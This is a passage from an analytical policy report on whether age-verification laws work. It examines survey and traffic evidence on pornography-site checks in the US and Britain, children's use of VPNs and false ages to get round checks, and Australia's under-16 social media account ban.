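How much the laws deterred minors also determines whether they were worth their cost to adults. Let h be the average harm that pornography does to a minor who views it, and b the average benefit to an adult who does. Ford estimates that there are about 25 adult viewers for every viewer aged 13 to 17. A law then does more good than harm only if:

share of minors deterred / share of adults deterred > 25 × b / h

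Ford uses surveys of VPN use to put the ratio on the left at 1.25, which would require a minor's harm to be more than 20 times an adult's benefit. But this ratio seems to compare the shares of young people and adults who use VPNs, and a block does not deter VPN users. In the surveys Ford cites, 41% of children aged 11 to 14 and 32% of adults used VPNs. If everyone else stopped viewing, the laws would deter 59% of minors and 68% of adults, a ratio of 0.87, and the harm would have to be about 29 times the benefit.

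Both calculations assume that everyone without a VPN stops watching, but the Comscore panel shows that most did not. Adults in the panel cut their total viewing time by 8%. If the share of adults who stopped was also 8%, a law that stopped every minor would have a ratio of 12.5, and the harm to a minor from watching would still have to be at least twice the benefit to an adult. The actual ratio is unknown because nobody in the US has measured the share of minors who stopped.

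### Britain, where the largest sites did check

Britain introduced similar rules for the whole country, with a regulator to enforce them. Its Online Safety Act has required highly effective age checks since January 2025 on sites that publish their own pornography, and since July 2025 on sites that host users' pornography. Unlike residents of most American states with such laws, British adults could pass a check and keep using Pornhub, until it stopped accepting new UK users in February 2026.

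Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found age checks on all ten of the most popular adult sites. XVideos and XNXX checked ages in Britain, although they had ignored the American laws. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult sites and fined seven providers, one of them £1.35 million. Of the sites it investigated, 73% went on to check ages or block British users. Enforcement is a likely reason XVideos and XNXX complied in Britain but not in America, although Ofcom's figures cannot rule out others, such as the size of the British market.

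Smaller sites are much less likely to comply. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 adult sites, and that the ten largest receive about a fifth of all visitors. Among the 200 or so most popular sites, about 90% of the high-traffic ones had age checks, compared with no more than 25% of the low-traffic ones.

In June 2026, 64 of the top 100 adult sites had age checks, up from 41 in August 2025. Another ten blocked British users, and the remaining 26 did neither. But the number with checks has fallen steadily since January, because sites without them have become popular enough to enter the top 100. A regulator that tracked a fixed list of sites would miss this displacement.

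Ofcom also compared traffic at 58 adult sites, using estimates from the web-analytics company Similarweb. Average daily visitors fell sharply at sites that introduced checks in July 2025, but stayed broadly stable at sites that never did. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, by between 8% and 365%. One of them went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. The largest percentage gains were at sites that started with very little traffic.

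These figures suggest that some users moved to the other 17 sites, but not that most of those who left the checked sites did. The rest may have gone to some of the thousands of sites that Ofcom did not track, used a VPN that Similarweb could not follow, or stopped watching. Ofcom also had no comparison group unaffected by the law, so it cannot separate the effect of the checks from other changes over the same months. The Comscore study had one, so its estimate of how much viewing stopped is more reliable, even though its panel is less representative.

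### What British children did

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) provides direct evidence about minors, which the American studies lack. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 701 children aged 8 to 14 had tracking software on their phones, tablets or computers for 28 days each. Of these, 54, or 8%, opened at least one pornography site. Ofcom counted any visit of a second or more, so the 8% includes children who met an age check and left, and perhaps some who clicked on an advert by mistake. Half of the 8% visited only sites with checks. The other half opened at least one site without a check, and Ofcom thinks they most likely saw pornography.

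The children visited 257 different sites, of which 121 (47%) had no age check. But only 1,137 of their 4,062 visits (28%) were to those sites, so the share of sites overstates how much of their activity took place without checks. Ofcom excluded from these totals one child who made 1,441 visits to seven unchecked sites of sexually explicit cartoons and accounted for more than half of the time that all the children spent on pornography sites. Including this child raises the unchecked share of visits from 28% to 47%.

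Ofcom interprets the fact that 65% of visits lasted less than 10 seconds as a sign that the checks turned children away. Children also flick between sites that have no checks, which weakens this evidence. At the two unchecked sites that the most children visited, 58% and 75% of visits were that short, compared with only 41% at Pornhub, where the check came before any content.

Better evidence comes from five children who opened pornography sites both in this study and in Ofcom's previous one, which took place before the July 2025 rules. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8. Four of the five visited more sites than before, perhaps looking for one that would let them in. One 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub in the earlier study, for 26 minutes. In the later one he visited 25 sites for a total of an hour, including 25 minutes on a single site without an age check.

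Five children are too few for a national estimate, and Ofcom does not compare the two full samples because it changed how it recruited and screened children. The study therefore shows which sites children reached under the new rules, but not how many stopped because of them. It also leaves out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are probably more likely to look for pornography. Within the sample, the share who opened a pornography site rose from 5% at ages 8 and 9 to 13% at ages 13 and 14.

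Search engines helped children find the sites without checks. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% went to one straight from a search engine at least once, which suggests they were looking for pornography. A 14-year-old in another Ofcom case study began an evening by searching Google for a video that would get him past age verification. He then went back and forth between Google and adult sites, opening 21 sites and leaving most within a minute.

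Ofcom ran its own searches to see what such a child would find. For general pornography searches, 33% of the results on Google's first page led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users, and 90% of the searches returned at least one such site. The figures for Bing were 54% and 98%, though Ofcom warns that differences in method make the two engines hard to compare. Ofcom tested what logged-out users would see. Google and Microsoft apply stricter settings by default to users they believe to be children, so a logged-in child might see fewer of these results.

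The law requires search engines to minimise children's exposure to pornography, but not to check ages. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on making sites without age checks harder to find. This would directly target the shift to them, without Ofcom having to identify and fine thousands of small sites one by one.

The study also misses some of the children who got round the checks. On an iPhone or iPad, turning on a VPN switched off the software that Ofcom used to record browsing, and recording resumed only when the child turned the software back on. Of the children who opened a pornography site, 38% did so on an iPhone. Ofcom acknowledges that it may have undercounted use.

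## VPNs, false ages and other ways round a check

About 650,000 people in the UK used VPN apps each day before Britain's main age-check duties took effect on 25 July 2025. That number rose to more than 1.4 million in mid-August and fell to around 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom figures reported in The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* (2025). Critics such as Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, argued that children might be using VPNs to get round the law. The rise is consistent with that claim, but adults avoiding the checks could also explain it.

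### Two counts of VPN users

Ofcom took its first figures from Apptopia, which estimates mobile app use, according to TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act*. In July 2026 Ofcom replaced them with Similarweb's estimates of 1.2 million daily VPN users before 25 July 2025 and 2.2 million since.

The two suppliers differ on whether the increase lasted. In Apptopia's figures, about two thirds of the initial increase had gone by November, which suggests that many people tried a VPN and soon gave it up. In Similarweb's figures, the increase lasted, and a million more people now use a VPN each day than before. Similarweb's estimate for the weeks before the law is nearly twice Apptopia's, although Ofcom describes the earlier count as slightly lower. Both estimates cover the same period, so the gap must come from the companies' methods, which makes the size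 of the later increase uncertain too.

Both counts cover only mobile apps, so they leave out VPNs on computers and on home routers, where one VPN can cover every device in the house. In the BMG Research survey, 40% of the children who had used a VPN had done so on a laptop. Daily counts also miss occasional users, and only about a third of those children used a VPN every day or almost every day.

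VPN use also makes it harder to tell how many people stopped watching pornography. Similarweb's estimate of daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. Similarweb can still recognise someone who turns on a VPN at the start of a visit, but it misses anyone who was already connected. Some of the apparent fall therefore probably reflects people who kept watching through a VPN.

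In June 2026 a member of the public asked Ofcom for its underlying evidence on VPN use and displacement, including how it distinguishes a real fall in activity from a move elsewhere. Ofcom refused on cost grounds, under a British law that lets it turn down requests that would take more than 18 hours of staff time, and suggested a narrower request (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

### Were the new users children?

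Similarweb's data does not show how much of the increase came from children or what people used VPNs for. The best evidence comes from surveys. In October 2025, 4% of parents told Ofcom that their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months, and 3% said their child was using one more often. The online safety charity Childnet found that 21% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a VPN. About a quarter of those users had started in the previous three months, and The Independent reported that this was in line with the year before.

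In May 2026, BMG Research asked child VPN users when they had started. Seven per cent said in the last month, 18% two to six months earlier and 29% seven to twelve months earlier. The seven-to-twelve-month period includes July 2025 but is too long to show a jump in a single week. Children also take up VPNs as they get older, so many would have started recently even without a new law.

However, VPN use rose among the teenagers with the most reason to want one. Ofcom surveyed people aged 16 and over who had watched pornography online. Among 16- and 17-year-olds who still watched it, the share who had ever used a VPN rose from 78% in September 2025 to 87% in February 2026. In the BMG survey of children in general, the figure for that age group was 31%. A national average can therefore hide heavy use among the teenagers the checks were meant to stop, although Ofcom's figure does not show that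 they used the VPN to watch pornography.

Adults also had a motive to avoid the checks. In the same Ofcom survey, 96% of the pornography users who had ways round them cited concern about their personal data as a reason. If the ratio in Britain is similar to Ford's American estimate of 25 adult viewers for every viewer aged 13 to 17, adults probably account for most of the new VPN users. No count of VPN users by age is available to test this inference.

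### What children told BMG Research

In the BMG survey, 26% of the children had used a VPN, ranging from 17% of those aged 11 and 12 to 31% of those aged 16 and 17. Only 7% of all children used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Some 39% had got round a check by some means, and another 14% had tried and failed. Of those who succeeded, 63% had pretended to be someone else and 27% had used settings or tools that made them appear to be in another country.

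Estimates of circumvention vary widely with the question.

| What children said they had done | Age group | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got round any age check, at any time | 11 to 17 | 39% | BMG Research |
| Changed their apparent country to get round a check | 11 to 17 | 10% | BMG Research |
| Used a VPN to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games | 11 to 17 | 7% | BMG Research |
| Used a VPN in the past six months for content or features meant for older people | 11 to 17 | 5% | Ofcom |
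| Got round a highly effective check in the past year | 13 to 17 | 5% | Ofcom |

The 39% includes children who got round checks that take no skill to beat. A 12-year-old who types a false birth year to join a game for over-13s counts the same as a 17-year-old who fools a face scan. Of the children counted, 60% had come across at least one of the stricter kinds of check, but BMG did not establish which check each child had beaten. The question also had no time limit, so some of the children may have got round a check before the law took effect.

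Of the children surveyed, 53% had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no check or an easy one. Much of this had little to do with the content the law restricts, so it isn't clear evidence of large-scale substitution. Among those who had picked a service with no check, 52% were looking for online games, 38% for chat or messaging apps and 32% for online shopping. Only 21%, or about 8% of all the children surveyed, were looking for adult content, which BMG defined to include violent material. BMG also warns that some children may have been thinking of sites that never needed an age check.

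More children tried to reach adult content by pretending to be older than by changing their location. On the most recent occasion, 35% of the children who had changed their apparent country were trying to reach adult content, compared with 20% of those who had pretended to be someone else. But more than twice as many children had pretended, so roughly 4% to 5% of all children had used each method for this purpose. A rule that stopped every child from using a VPN would not have stopped children from giving false ages.

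Children may also hide what they do. Parents usually started the BMG survey and then passed the device to their child, who might expect them to see the answers. Four per cent of all children said they had changed their apparent country to get past a check, although they had not reported using a VPN earlier in the survey. BMG suggests that a reminder that their individual answers would not be shared may have encouraged them. Some children may exaggerate, but these late admissions are direct evidence that others held back. Parents are an even worse source, as only 25% thought their child had got round a check, while 39% of children said they had.

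### Beating the stricter checks

Pretending to be older does not usually involve a strict check. When BMG asked the children who had done it how they did so, 45% said they gave a false date of birth, 11% said they used a parent's or relative's ID, 5% someone else's ID, and 6% altered images or a disguise.

The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, told Ofcom that people had tried fake driving licences and avatars from computer games. Users reportedly got past the face scans on Reddit and Discord with pictures of a video game character. The association says these tricks typically work only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. It has an interest in saying so, but Ofcom also found that some services that scanned faces or ID photos had no liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.

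Some services also lacked a challenge age, a pass mark set above 18 to allow for errors in age-estimation software. If the software estimates a 17-year-old's age as 20, the teenager gets in when the pass mark is 18 but would need another form of proof if it were 25.

Many services check age only once, so a child who passes with an adult's help can keep access for years. Ofcom suggests that services consider repeating the check, or requiring a new one after a suspicious login. It also says it has no reliable evidence from large enough samples on how many children get round checks.

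### What users lose by getting round a check

A VPN user in Britain who appears to be abroad may lose the protections that British law requires. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Children* (2025), one speaker argued that this could expose children to more extreme, illegal or unmoderated content. The government minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that evidence was limited. Protections tied to a child's account could still apply, because the service would have the child's age on record.

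The BMG survey gives some support to the speaker's concern. Among children who had got round a check, 67% of current VPN users had seen harmful content afterwards, compared with 43% of those who had never used a VPN. VPN users tend to be older, but BMG found that age did not fully explain the difference. Children's intentions may explain more of it, since those who changed their location were more likely to have already been looking for adult content.

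Children can also lose protection against other people. Among those who had got round a check and had recently heard from an adult they did not know, 29% said this had happened only after they got round it. BMG did not measure how often the same children had heard from such adults before, so its figures are not enough to calculate the rise in harm per hour that the harm formula requires.

A VPN also hides the sites a person visits from their internet provider but lets the VPN company see them. A free VPN needs some other source of income, which may include selling data about its users. Of the children who currently used a VPN, 36% said theirs was free, as did 64% of those who had set one up themselves. BMG does not identify the VPNs, so it is unclear how many of these children were using a company that would treat their data worse than their internet provider would. Among child users, 81%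 said a VPN made them feel safer, but this does not show whether they were safer.

Getting round a check may protect an adult's privacy, because they don't have to hand over an ID photo. Ofcom cites a breach at a contractor that handled age appeals for the chat service Discord. The breach may have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users.

Global Partners Digital (2026) and other organisations wrote in a July open letter that people on public Wi-Fi, remote workers, students, small businesses, journalists and survivors of domestic abuse rely on VPNs for security. They cited Ofcom research in which only about 3% of children had used a VPN to reach restricted content, and concluded that the evidence does not support the assumption that young people use VPNs to get past age limits. The research does show that some young people do this, though they are a minority.

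### Whether to restrict VPNs

In August 2025 Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, called for age checks on VPNs, according to Tom's Guide's *New UK report recommends children should be blocked from using VPNs*. Her office's report suggested changing the Online Safety Act to require them. The next month Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told the Lords that services promoting VPNs as a way past age checks could face enforcement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). In March 2026 the government opened a public consultation on whether to put an age limit on VPNs, according to TechRadar's *'No approach is a silver bullet'*.

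A paper by the European Parliament's research service describes a surge in the use of VPNs to get past age checks and reports the view that only people above a digital age of majority should have access to them, according to Biometric Update's *VPNs on regulatory block in EU, UK*. The Michigan proposal in the US goes further, because it would affect adults and companies as well as children.

Opponents argue that an age limit on VPNs would hurt people who use them for privacy. To keep children out, a VPN company would have to check everyone's age, including that of adults who want to stay anonymous. The Global Encryption Coalition, in *GEC Steering Committee Response to UK DSIT Consultation on Age-Based Restrictions*, says that such limits would expand data collection on all users. The digital rights group Open Rights Group, in *New briefing warns against restricting VPNs*, calls the limits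 technically unworkable and expects them to bring little benefit to under-18s.

In July 2026 the government decided not to restrict VPNs. Stan (2026), in *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan*, attributed the decision to the BMG survey, which she said showed that most children who use VPNs do so for privacy. Privacy was the most common reason, but fewer than a third of VPN users gave it, even though they could choose several. Separately from reaching age-restricted services, 18% used a VPN to see age-restricted content on platforms they already used. The survey's finding that false ages are a more common way round the checks than VPNs supports the decision better.

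The government did not leave VPNs alone entirely. Its formal response to the consultation was DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Written evidence to a parliamentary committee, which Mark (2026), in *U.K. government makes its first move against VPN’s*, reproduced in late November, lists three steps that the technology secretary had announced:

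- Ofcom will research how services could detect VPNs and other workarounds, and whether suspected circumvention should trigger another age check.
- The government will ask VPN companies to make their products harder for children to get without a parent's consent, for example through credit card checks.
- Parents will receive guidance on how VPNs work, including the risks on shared devices.

None of these is a ban or an age limit, although Mark reports that the government will go further if they are not enough. Mark calls them the government's first move against VPNs, but according to the evidence, the minister had already announced them.

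Parental consent would change little for many children who use VPNs. A parent pays for the VPN in 43% of cases, and 18% of child users use one already set up at home. Consent would matter more for the 37% who set up a VPN themselves, most of whom use free ones. But the government is only asking companies to cooperate. If only the better-known VPN companies add checks, children may move to companies that ignore the request, as adult-site users did in the US. Those companies may handle personal data less carefully. Nobody has yet measured whether this would happen.

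If services themselves look for VPNs, children can avoid the check by changing VPN company only if the service fails to recognise the new one. But detecting a VPN does not show whether its user is an adult or a child, so the service would have to check the age of both. An adult who uses a VPN for work might then face an age check on every site that applies this rule.

Of the children in the BMG survey who had got round checks, 44% said checks that are harder to beat would discourage them, 40% said the threat of a permanent account ban would, and 39% said a message to their parents would. Only 12% said that nothing would. The children were predicting their own behaviour, so these figures may overstate the effect, but a permanent ban or a message to parents could deter a child whichever way they got round the check.

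Britain plans to bar under-16s from some social media services in spring 2027, which will give them a new reason to get round age checks. Of the children who had pretended to be older, 41% were trying to get onto social media platforms they were too young for. TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act* reported in November 2026 that VPN companies said more age limits of this kind would backfire. The companies have a commercial interest in the argument, since each new restriction may increase their sales.

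## Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

Australia was the first country to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. The law, commonly called a social media ban, restricts only accounts, so a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in.

The law puts the whole duty on the companies. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, told the streaming service Kick in a notice that platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts (*Log 196 Document set*, 2026). Courts can fine a company up to A$49.5 million (US$33 million) for systemic failures, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*. Children who keep an account and their parents face no penalty, and a parent's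 consent does not exempt a child.

The regulator, eSafety, considers ten platforms to be covered by the law: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law does not cover messaging services such as WhatsApp or games such as Roblox. eSafety cannot make the final decision on which platforms are covered. Each company must judge whether it meets the legal definition, and a court decides if eSafety disagrees. According to eSafety's *Platforms on notice to comply with Social Media Minimum Age*, companies must keep reviewing that judgement, particularly when they add features or people start using the service differently. An app that attracted many displaced teenagers could therefore come under the law later.

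### Accounts fell, but use barely did

The most detailed evidence comes from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The regulator surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with one parent, in November and December 2025, and surveyed about a quarter of them again in March and April 2026. The results cover the 803 children who were still under 16 at the second survey, comparing the same children before and after the law took effect.

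| What eSafety measured, ages 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a covered platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a covered platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Reddit (covered) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Used Pinterest (not on eSafety's list) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used BeReal (not on eSafety's list) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Messaged or called people online at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
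| Played online games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |

The number of children with an account fell by a fifth, but the number using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. Many children watch without an account or borrow someone else's. After the ban, 73.6% of the children had used YouTube in the past four weeks, but 23.3% had their own account there.

eSafety followed individual children, so it could track those who lost their accounts. Of all the children surveyed, 13% had an account before the ban but none three months later. This group was made up of the 10% of all children who still used a covered platform without their own account and the 3% who had not used one in the past four weeks. Some of that 3% may have moved to other apps or may have lost interest even without the law, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how many children stopped using social media because of the ban.

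About a third of the children who had held an account (34.7%) said a platform had shut one down because of the law, but the number of account holders fell by only a fifth. Some children had accounts on several platforms, and some opened new ones.

### Why the accounts survived

Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said their account listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said a platform's age check had got their age wrong. Fewer had taken steps to keep their access. About 12% had used a method such as make-up or another person's ID, 10.9% had a parent's help, 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one, and 7.4% had used a VPN. Children could give more than one reason.

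The most common reason is noncompliance, since neither the child nor the platform did anything. False ages are harder to classify. A child who typed a false birth year was evading the rule, but a platform that kept relying on that year was not properly applying the rule either, because eSafety had told platforms before the law took effect that a typed age alone would not be enough.

The ban therefore shifted little use to other platforms in its first months because it had removed little use from the restricted ones. Similarly, in the American case, about half of the time spent on adult sites was on sites that imposed no restriction. In Australia, however, the gap in the restrictions was on the biggest platforms, so most children had no need to look for an alternative.

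For the same reason, the 7.4% figure for VPNs is a poor guide to what children would do if platforms did check. Teenagers in another survey reported far more workarounds. *Why Bans Fail*, a working paper by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), found that 44% mentioned a false birth date at sign-up, 42% an older relative's account and 30% a VPN. These figures are for teenagers affected by the restrictions and include methods they had seen as well as those they had used, which probably explains much of the difference. In the same survey, 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not had an account removed.

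### Other apps, messaging and AI chatbots

The rises in the table look like substitution, and eSafety calls them early signals of a possible "redistribution" of children's time. But it also says it is unclear whether they were a response to the ban or ordinary fluctuations. The platforms that rose include Reddit and Kick (up from 0.2% to 1.1%), and children who moved to either were still on platforms covered by the ban.

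The timing of the surveys adds to the doubt, because daily messaging might have risen without the ban. The first survey took place as the Australian school year was ending, and the second a couple of months into the next one. By then the children were several months older, and some had started secondary school, where new classmates set up group chats. A comparison group would help separate the effect of the ban from the effect of these changes. eSafety's second survey also reached about 200 teenagers aged 16 or older, who could have served as that group, but the report leaves them out.

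The size of the changes also fits poorly with a large shift from social media to messaging. Daily messaging rose by 11.8 percentage points, while use of the covered platforms fell by 4.4 points. Even if every child who gave up the platforms had started messaging daily, they would account for little more than a third of the rise. Other children could have moved some of their time from social media to messaging, but as a group the children reported using social media as often as before. Girls messaged more often and used social media just as much, while boys reported using social media less often. If messaging had replaced social media, the children who cut back should have been the ones who messaged more.

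A commercial survey by the research company Pureprofile found more switching, with under-16s moving to services such as YouTube Kids and the chat service Discord, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). eSafety's data do not support the claim about YouTube Kids, which 28.3% of children used before the ban and 29.1% used afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

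The result most relevant to AI rules is that there was no statistically significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants and companions. This is reassuring about the ban as it operated, but it is little evidence of what an effective ban would do, because most children still had their social media and so had no need to replace it with a chatbot. The survey also asked about all three kinds of AI together, so a child who used a homework assistant less and a companion chatbot more could have given the same answer both times.

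Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the ban. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some parents may have assumed that the law had solved the problem, and some children may have started to hide their use. Parents may also have been less willing to admit to a regulator that a child was still online. If the first two explanations are right, the ban could make the remaining use more harmful even without shifting it to other services, because fewer adults would notice when something went wrong.

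### Teenagers on either side of 16

A study in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) did include teenagers whom the law does not restrict. Its researchers surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the ban and again three months after it began. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* reports how the share who used social media every day changed in each age group:

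| Age | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 13 | 51% | 49% |
| 14 to 15 | 78% | 69% |
| 16 | 80% | 89% |

Daily use fell by 9 points among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose by 9 points among 16-year-olds. If it would otherwise have risen as much in the younger group, the ban lowered it by 18 points. That is a large effect for a law that most teenagers said had not kept them off the platforms. But the 16-year-olds are a single year group in a small sample, so some of their rise could be due to chance. They may also have differed from the younger teenagers in other ways. For example, some may have just become old enough to open accounts freely.

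Fourteen- and 15-year-olds cut their time on social media from about two and a half hours a day to two. They seem to have used the platforms less without leaving them. More than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms through their own, alternative or shared accounts, according to the Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*. A study that counted only whether teenagers used a platform at all would have missed most of the change.

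### The tipping-point argument

Bursztyn and colleagues asked why so few teenagers stayed off the platforms and whether the number was likely to grow. In March and April 2026 they surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would have used the platforms at the same rate as the older group without a ban, about 27% of those who would have used them were staying off. The researchers first called this share compliance and, in a later version of the paper, adherence.

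The adherence estimate depends on the comparison group. Use rises with age, so a comparison with older teenagers may overstate how many younger ones would have used the platforms without the ban. Adherence would be about 21% if the comparison were only with 16-year-olds, 81% of whom had used a platform, and 35% if it were with American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom had. The researchers also checked whether teenagers were hiding their use, with a technique that lets people answer truthfully without revealing their own answer to the interviewer. It gave almost the same share of users, 64.5%.

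Among the teenagers who still used the platforms, 42% said they did so because their friends did, and 27% because they feared missing out. The share of teenagers using the platforms rose with the number of their five closest friends they believed were still there, from 15% for none to 86% for all five. This does not prove that friends influence one another, since teenagers also choose friends with similar habits and tend to assume that others behave as they do.

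In a separate survey, the researchers asked 328 teenagers what share of their peers would have to stay off the platforms before they would do so too. The 14- and 15-year-olds answered 68% on average, but believed that only about 30% of their peers were staying off.

Bursztyn and colleagues used these answers to predict where adherence would settle. Let x be the share of teenagers who are off the platforms, and let F(x) be the share who would be willing to stay off if x of their peers did. If F(x) is smaller than x, some of those who are off will go back. Suppose 27 in 100 teenagers are off, but only 20 in 100 are willing to stay off when 27 are. Seven return, which leaves the group too small for some of the remaining 20, so they return as well. The share stops falling when everyone still off is willing to stay off with the number who remain, which is where F(x) = x.

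In the survey answers, that point was at about 15%. The researchers also reached a similar figure another way. They asked teenagers who were off the platforms whether they would stay off if only a third of their peers did, and 42% said no. If 42% of the 27% went back, about 16% would still be off the platforms.

On average, teenagers said they would need two thirds adherence to stay off social media themselves, but the survey does not show that adherence would last once it reached that level. At almost every level of adherence, including two thirds, the share of teenagers willing to stay off was smaller than the share needed to maintain it. A brief crackdown that raised adherence to two thirds would therefore probably not be enough. The platforms would have to keep children out, or teenagers would have to become willing to leave when fewer of their friends do.

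Teenagers might not obey the ban partly because they worry about popularity. In the survey, 44% said that those who obeyed it were less popular than those who did not, and 5% said they were more popular. The researchers contrast this with smoking, where well-connected people quit together and the remaining smokers ended up at the edge of their social circles.

Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed teenagers again in June 2026. Their revised paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that adherence had fallen from about 25% to about 5% in two months. Weekly use among 14- and 15-year-olds rose from 64% to 92%, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. Half of the teenagers in the June survey said they had left at least one banned platform at first and then gone back. Adherence also fell among the 93 teenagers who answered both surveys, so a change in who took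 part does not explain the drop.

Adherence fell, as the argument predicted, but to well below 15%. Either teenagers overstated how willing they were to stay off the platforms, or something else also drove them back. The June figures imply that about 98% of comparable teenagers would have used the platforms without a ban, while the April calculation assumed 87%. If the 98% figure comes from older Australians surveyed in June, their use had risen too, and part of the jump was unrelated to the ban.

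eSafety's survey gives a more hopeful picture of what teenagers think of one another. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0% in three months, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Those children were as young as 10, while the tipping-point estimates come from 14- and 15-year-olds who mostly had accounts and friends on the platforms already. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that children who reach their teens without ever having had an account may be easier to keep off, although older teenagers could still draw them in.

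The paper suggests changing the rule or the incentives around it. One option is to set the limit by school grade, because on average nearly four in ten of a 15-year-old's classmates are 16 or older and can use the platforms openly. Another is to limit time instead of access, which 72% of under-16s said they would prefer to a ban. Bursztyn runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, and Duckworth holds shares in it. The paper states that the company had no role in the research, but their interest in it is relevant to the recommendation of time limits.

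### What stronger enforcement could change

Bursztyn and colleagues condition their forecast on platforms not getting much better at finding and removing underage accounts. If teenagers cannot get back onto a platform, their willingness to comply matters less, and each account that stays closed also makes the platform less useful to that teenager's friends. Firm enforcement can change what companies do, as it seems to have done with most of the adult sites that Ofcom investigated in Britain. If half of the Australian children with accounts had never been asked about their age, asking them was an obvious first step for platforms.

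Enforcement has been slow. On 31 March 2026, eSafety said in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* that it had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and was gathering evidence against them. It has to persuade a court that a company failed to take reasonable steps. There is no fixed checklist for this. According to eSafety's compliance update (2026), the judgement covers everything a platform has done, what is technically feasible and the kind of service it runs. A company that has closed many accounts can cite them in its defence, even if it has missed many more.

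After the BMJ study appeared in June, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he wanted the ban to be as strong as possible (The Next Web, *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, 2026). In August a Senate committee backed a bill to give the regulator more authority and raise the penalties (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026). By 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the commissioner was using new powers to prepare Federal Court cases over all five services, but had not filed any (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). Australia's highest court began hearing the challenges to the law in early November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

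Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had removed more than 750,000 accounts by August. The total reached 1,536,000 by 6 December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), so about half of the removals came in the last four months. Meta attributed the removals to AI detection, easier reporting for parents and stronger efforts to stop teenagers from registering again. The total counts accounts rather than children, so a child who loses three accounts is counted three times.

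Some Australian teenagers who lost a social media account kept or created another. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a small study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, for which researchers surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Of these, 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created at least one, so at least 26 had done both. Respondents' daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024, although the gap of two and a half years weakens the comparison.

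Stronger checks, such as face scans on every platform, could also turn much of today's noncompliance into circumvention. In the first survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, three quarters of the 14- and 15-year-olds thought the restrictions were easy or very easy to get round, and few had yet needed to try hard. Pureprofile found that 31% of children had had their face scanned, and that nearly half of those had passed as older than 16.

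The regulator was not investigating Reddit, X, Kick, Threads or Twitch, so a crackdown on the five platforms it was investigating could push teenagers towards others that the law also covers. Meta argues for a single age check in the phone's operating system or app store, which would apply to all the platforms. This would also move the cost and responsibility away from Meta.

eSafety surveyed the families again in June and July 2026, and it plans another round for November and December, the same months as the first survey. Comparing those two rounds will remove most of the effect of the season, though the children will be a year older. The *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, as the regulator calls the whole project, also records app use and time of day on the phones of families who agree to it. If children who lose their accounts start opening Discord or a companion chatbot at the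 hours they used to spend on TikTok, these records could pick it up where a survey about the past four weeks would not.

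## What happened when whole platforms were closed or blocked

Most Australian teenagers did not need a substitute for social media, because they could still use the platforms. By contrast, when police seize a site's servers or internet providers block it, users have to get round the block, go elsewhere or stop. Their choice depends largely on what is still available, such as the same films on a rival site, the rest of a large forum, or a network with looser rules.

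### The shutdown of kino.to

On 8 June 2011 German police seized kino.to, then Germany's dominant site for watching unlicensed films and television. The site was a searchable catalogue of 1.3 million links to videos on file storage services known as cyberlockers. Its owners ran the storage behind only about 1% of the links, so the raid removed the catalogue but left most of the videos online.

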